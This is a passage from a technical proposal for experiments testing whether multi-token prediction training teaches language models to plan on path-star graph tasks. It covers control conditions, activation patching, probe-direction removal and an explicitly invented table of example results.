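| MTP with no gradient from the extra heads to the trunk | Having the heads, without their effect on the trunk | Only with heads added to finished models |
| Extra heads predict later tokens from another sequence | An extra loss of the same form that carries no information about this sequence's future | Similar controls in malware detection and in a routing experiment |
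| Extra heads predict earlier tokens | Extra practice on this sequence, without its future | Proposed |

The NTP model needs proper tuning because NTP models can memorise graphs. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments with five arms, the NTP model got 97% of its training graphs right but only 20% of new ones. A fair comparison must include better regularisation, although this may not make the model search instead of memorise.

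Random-token replacement would be a poor choice of noise here, although it beat offset prediction in Chen and colleagues' text experiments. Replacing a node in the graph can break the route, and replacing one in the answer makes the Clever Hans shortcut unreliable. Dropout mostly avoids both problems.

In the stopped-gradient run, the extra heads learn to predict later tokens, but their errors don't change the trunk:

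$$L = -\log P_1(x_{t+1}\mid z_t) - \lambda\sum_{i=2}^{3}\log P_i(x_{t+i}\mid \mathrm{sg}[z_t]).$$

This control cuts gradients between the heads and the trunk, whereas the myopic training of Wu and colleagues cut them between positions. The trunk then receives exactly the NTP gradient, so the model should match an NTP model trained with the same settings and random seed. Any difference points to a mistake in the setup. The heads also measure how well an NTP trunk supports forecasts.

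The control fails if the heads share an output matrix with the next-token head, as they do in many MTP models. Teoh trained two kinds of MTP model whose extra losses sent the same type of gradient into the trunk and differed only in the gradient reaching the shared output matrix. The effective rank of that matrix was 437 in one and 321 in the other, against 496 for NTP. The extra loss can therefore change next-token predictions through this matrix, bypassing the trunk. Gradient clipping can also undermine the control. Many training programs shrink the whole gradient when it gets too large, so large gradients in the heads would also shrink the trunk's updates. Clipping the heads' gradients separately from the trunk's prevents this.

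### Targets with nothing to teach about the future

With borrowed futures, the heads at the centre of one graph must predict nodes from another graph's answer. If each graph draws its labels at random from a set of 100, the best forecast gives every label a probability of 1%, for a loss of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. The heads soon learn this, after which the extra loss adds almost nothing but noise. The random-bit control in *ALOHA* failed to provide a lasting training signal for the same reason.

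When the training graphs repeat, each graph should keep the same borrowed future, so that the model can memorise these targets as it can memorise real ones. If the researchers drew new futures on every pass, the model could not memorise them and could ignore them more easily than MTP's real targets. *ALOHA* similarly computed each random bit from the file's contents, so that a file had the same bit each time it appeared.

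In ordinary text, a head trained on borrowed futures can still learn that "the" is common, and if the borrowed passage comes from the same document, it can learn the topic. Researchers could leave the heads much less to learn by taking the passages from other documents and giving the heads the correct token frequencies at the start.

There is little evidence on how shuffled targets affect a model's main network. In *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing*, shuffling did almost no harm, but the main network was frozen, so the experiment couldn't test this. Training changed only about 0.85 million of the model's 157.5 million parameters, in the parts that decide how much computation each token receives.

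Past tokens have the opposite problem, because they may teach something useful. Training a head to output the token ten places back also trains the trunk to store and retrieve earlier text. In Huang and colleagues' two-layer network, MTP taught the model to copy the preceding token, a step that a past-token target could teach directly. If past tokens helped as much as later ones, MTP's benefit on graphs would probably come from learning such operations and not from forecasting.

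Fetching a token from a fixed distance is also easier than finding a route. Researchers would need to use pilot runs to look for distances at which the extra loss falls about as slowly as it does under MTP. If no distance is hard enough, the control can still show that past tokens help, but a lack of improvement would be weak evidence that they don't.

In both controls, researchers would adjust the weight $\lambda$ until the extra gradient reaching the trunk has the same average size as under MTP. Teoh found that most of the gradient MTP adds is noisy, so a noisy control is a fair comparison.

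### Matching everything else

Three extra heads raised the training compute of Teoh's largest model from 8.16 to 10.28 billion operations per token, an increase of 26%. In the proposed experiment, four of the five runs have the same heads and use almost the same compute. The NTP run has no extra heads, so it needs two versions, one with the same number of training steps as the other runs and one with enough extra steps to match their compute.

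It is better to report both than to choose one. Czinczoll and colleagues gave their models with larger heads 12% to 21% more text to train the added parameters sufficiently. This was reasonable, but their comparisons therefore mix the effect of the objective with the effect of more text.

Each run would get the same number of tuning trials, say 30, to choose its learning rate, weight decay, dropout and, if it has an extra loss, the weight of that loss. In Teoh's tests, lowering this weight improved next-token prediction but made the forecasts worse. Researchers would choose the settings on one set of graphs, retrain with new random seeds, and test on graphs not used for tuning. They would report accuracy both at the best checkpoint, chosen on the tuning graphs, and at the end of training, to show whether an extra loss only delays overfitting.

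### Tasks that separate the explanations

The main task is the path-star graph with five arms and 100 labels. It varies in three ways:

- The model sees either new graphs at every step or 200,000 graphs many times.
- The training text either shows all the correct earlier nodes, which allows the shortcut, or hides some of them, as Frydenlund did.
- The arms have either four or six nodes, counting the centre. With a horizon of three tokens, the end of a four-node arm is just within reach from the centre, and the end of a six-node arm is two tokens beyond it.

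Hiding nodes keeps the graph the same, whereas switching to Huang and colleagues' binary trees would change it. Frydenlund's results suggest that hiding nodes also makes the search easier to learn, so researchers would hide them in all five runs.

The longer arms test whether the model has learned a method of searching or only how to produce targets at the trained distances. If MTP helps only when the end node is within the horizon, the second explanation is more likely. Huang and colleagues' three-token models solved arms that ended one step beyond the horizon, which is some evidence of a more general method.

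Five kinds of training and eight versions of the task make 40 combinations. With ten random seeds for each combination, the experiment needs 400 models. Most of them could be as small as the 25-million-parameter network that Huang and colleagues examined. Three seeds, the usual number, are too few. When Czinczoll and colleagues trained a model to predict summaries of later text, its accuracy on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown was 39.2%, 17.7% and 47.7% with three seeds.

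The test should score each node separately, because a score for the whole route doesn't show which nodes the model can predict. In Frydenlund's training curves, the model first learned to write the start node, which the question names. It next learned the end node, which always came at the same place in the answer, and then the nodes it could find with the shortcut. Its accuracy on the first node after the centre, the only one that requires looking ahead, stayed at chance on new graphs even as it rose on the training graphs.

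The researchers would therefore report accuracy at the branch point and at the forced steps separately. To measure accuracy at the forced steps, they would give the model the correct first step, as Trainin and colleagues did in a version of the task that removes the choice. If MTP improves accuracy only at the forced steps, it has taught the model to follow edges. Planning is a possible explanation if MTP improves accuracy at the branch point in models that already follow edges well.

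Testing on Countdown would show whether the results extend beyond graphs. Czinczoll and colleagues have already checked, after each equation in a model's solution, whether the remaining numbers could still make the target. Their NTP models solved 46.4% of problems with new targets, and MTP models that predicted eight tokens with parallel heads solved 58.1%. From the first equation onwards, the MTP models also more often left numbers that could still make the target, which suggests that they took later equations into account when choosing the first.

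A model could also do this by habit, for instance by preferring equations that leave small, flexible numbers. To test for this, researchers could pose the same four numbers with two targets that require different first equations. A model that plans should change its first equation to suit the target rather than write the same one for both out of habit.

### Moving a later step from one graph to another

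The next step is to alter the hidden states of matched pairs of NTP and MTP models. The rhyming experiments altered hidden states, but not in matched pairs. Huang and colleagues and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied such pairs without altering their hidden states.

The main method is activation patching. Researchers run a model on two inputs, copy a hidden state from one run into the same position and layer of the other, and let the second run continue. If the output changes, the copied state contained something the model uses.

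Take the taxi's graph again, with the answer begun:

`5,8 | 3,9 | 7,5 | 9,1 | 8,2 | 7,3 / 7,2 = 7`

The model should now write 5, because the route to 2 is 7, 5, 8, 2. The other arm is 7, 3, 9, 1. The simplest patch copies a hidden state from a run on the same graph with 1 as the destination, where the correct next step is 3. If this makes the model write 3, the copied state contained either the new destination or a later step, which would suggest a plan, or just the finished answer, "write 3", which would not.

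A different source graph can separate these possibilities:

`4,9 | 0,2 | 7,0 | 9,6 | 2,5 | 7,4 / 7,6 = 7`

The route here is 7, 4, 9, 6, so the correct next step is 4. Suppose the model works backwards and, at some middle layer, its hidden state at the final 7 contains the 9 but not yet the 4. Researchers copy that state into the model's run on the taxi's graph. If the upper layers use it to look up which node leads to 9, they will find 3, because that graph has an edge from 3 to 9.

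| Next step after the patch | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 5 | The model doesn't use what this state contains, or has the same information elsewhere |
| 4 | The state already contained the finished answer |
| 3 | The model used the later step, 9, to choose its present one |

The answer 3 is wrong for both questions, so the model can't have copied it from either run. But with only two arms, a patch that only disrupts the model's computation could also change the answer from 5 to 3. The real test therefore uses five arms, so that a disrupted model switching to another arm at random would pick the predicted one only a quarter of the time.

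The model could also do the search at another position, such as the one where it reads the destination. Researchers would patch each position and layer on one set of graphs, choose the patch that works best, and report its result on new graphs. If they reported the result on the same graphs they used to choose the patch, some patch would probably seem to work by chance.

### Removing information about later steps

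Patching shows that a later step can change the choice. Removing that information shows whether the model needs it. Researchers first train linear probes to read the second and third nodes of the route from the hidden state at the centre. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions these probes use, and $\bar z$ is the average hidden state, then

$$z' = \bar z + (I - UU^\top)(z - \bar z)$$

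replaces the state's position along those directions with the average and leaves the rest unchanged. The probes serve only to find the directions, and their accuracy doesn't count as a result.

Any large change to a hidden state can damage a model, so the researchers also remove random directions for comparison. Hidden states should vary about as much along these random directions as along the directions being tested, so that both removals move the hidden state about the same distance. Matching only the number of directions doesn't ensure this, because hidden states vary far more along some directions than others.

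The probes may also pick up the answer, which is the next node. If the model represents "8 comes next" and "8 comes after next" in similar ways, removing one will damage the other. Researchers can check for this at the forced steps, where the model needs to know the next node but doesn't have to search for it. Removing information about later steps should reduce accuracy at the branch point and leave accuracy at the forced steps almost unchanged.

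Researchers also have to repeat both interventions in the NTP model. The comparison is fair only on problems that both models can solve, because an NTP model that guesses has no plan to disturb. Researchers could use only graphs where both models choose the right first step whichever of the five end nodes is the goal. Five independent guesses would all be right on only about one graph in 3,000.

### What each explanation predicts

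The table assumes that researchers have tuned every run equally well. The last column applies to graphs that both models solve.

| Explanation | New graphs, shortcut available | New graphs, shortcut blocked | Uninformative targets | Changing a later step in the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later tokens teach planning | MTP ahead at the branch point | MTP still ahead | Little or no gain | Changes the choice, more often in MTP models |
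| MTP removes the shortcut | MTP ahead | No gap | Little or no gain | Same effect in both |
| MTP gives practice at lookups | MTP ahead | MTP ahead, probably by less | Past tokens help; borrowed futures don't | Same effect in both |
| Regularisation | No gap | No gap | Help as much as MTP, but only on repeated graphs | Same effect in both |
| Extra compute or better tuning | No gap | No gap | No gain | Same effect in both |

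More than one explanation may be right. MTP could both remove the shortcut and regularise. Its advantage would then be larger on repeated graphs than on new ones, and blocking the shortcut would remove only part of that advantage.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. They are percentages of correct choices at the branch point, averaged over ten seeds, on graphs with the shortcut blocked. With five arms, random guessing would score 20%. Two columns show results that would fit planning, and two show results that would fit regularisation.

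| Training | Planning, new graphs | Planning, repeated graphs | Regularisation, new graphs | Regularisation, repeated graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTP, untuned | 62 | 41 | 62 | 41 |
| NTP, tuned | 62 | 53 | 62 | 53 |
| MTP | 84 | 73 | 61 | 55 |
| Borrowed futures | 61 | 54 | 61 | 54 |
| Past tokens | 66 | 57 | 62 | 54 |

On repeated graphs, MTP beats untuned NTP by a wide margin in both cases, so that comparison alone can't distinguish between the explanations. Testing on new graphs can distinguish between them. In the planning case, MTP scores 18 points higher on new graphs than the best control, which is trained on past tokens. If the standard deviation of this gap across seeds is 10 points, its 95% confidence interval is about 11 to 25 points.

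That result would show that the content of later tokens matters. To connect it with planning, the researchers then remove directions from the hidden states, using graphs that both models solve for every end node:

| Model | Accuracy before | Random directions removed | Future-related directions removed | Extra loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTP, tuned | 100 | 94 | 80 | 14 |
| MTP | 100 | 95 | 55 | 40 |

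Removing information about later steps lowers both models' performance, but the MTP model loses 26 points more. This interaction between the training objective and the intervention is the result that would support the claim. With a standard deviation of 12 points between seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 17 to 35 points.

The patching test should give the same result as removing the probes' directions. The NTP model might store its plan in a form that linear probes miss. Removing those directions would then barely affect its performance, but copying in a whole hidden state from another graph would still change its choice, and the 26-point difference would reflect how each model stores its plan rather than how much it relies on one.

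### What would refute the claim

The claim that training on later tokens teaches planning would fail on this task if training on borrowed futures or past tokens improved performance on new graphs as much as MTP did, or if a tuned NTP model matched MTP once the shortcut was blocked. It would also fail if MTP improved accuracy at the branch point but changing the model's representation of a goal or later step never affected its choice. Before accepting that last result, researchers would have to show that their method can detect a plan, for example by testing it on a small network built to search backwards.

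If the MTP model were more accurate but the interventions affected both models equally, only part of the claim would hold. MTP would make planning easier to learn without giving the trained model a different way of planning. This would still be useful, because a model that learns to plan from less data or at a smaller size is cheaper to train.

The researchers should decide in advance on the smallest gap that would matter, say five points, because a non-significant result alone wouldn't refute the claim. An interval from −2 to 4 points would then count against the claim, while with one from −8 to 20 they would need to run more seeds.

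Experiments on small graphs can't show what happens in large language models, so the decisive experiments would need to be repeated on text, using Countdown or rhyming couplets to test planning. This should be affordable. Teoh trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters on 31.5 billion tokens each, mostly with personal funds and eight rented graphics processors.
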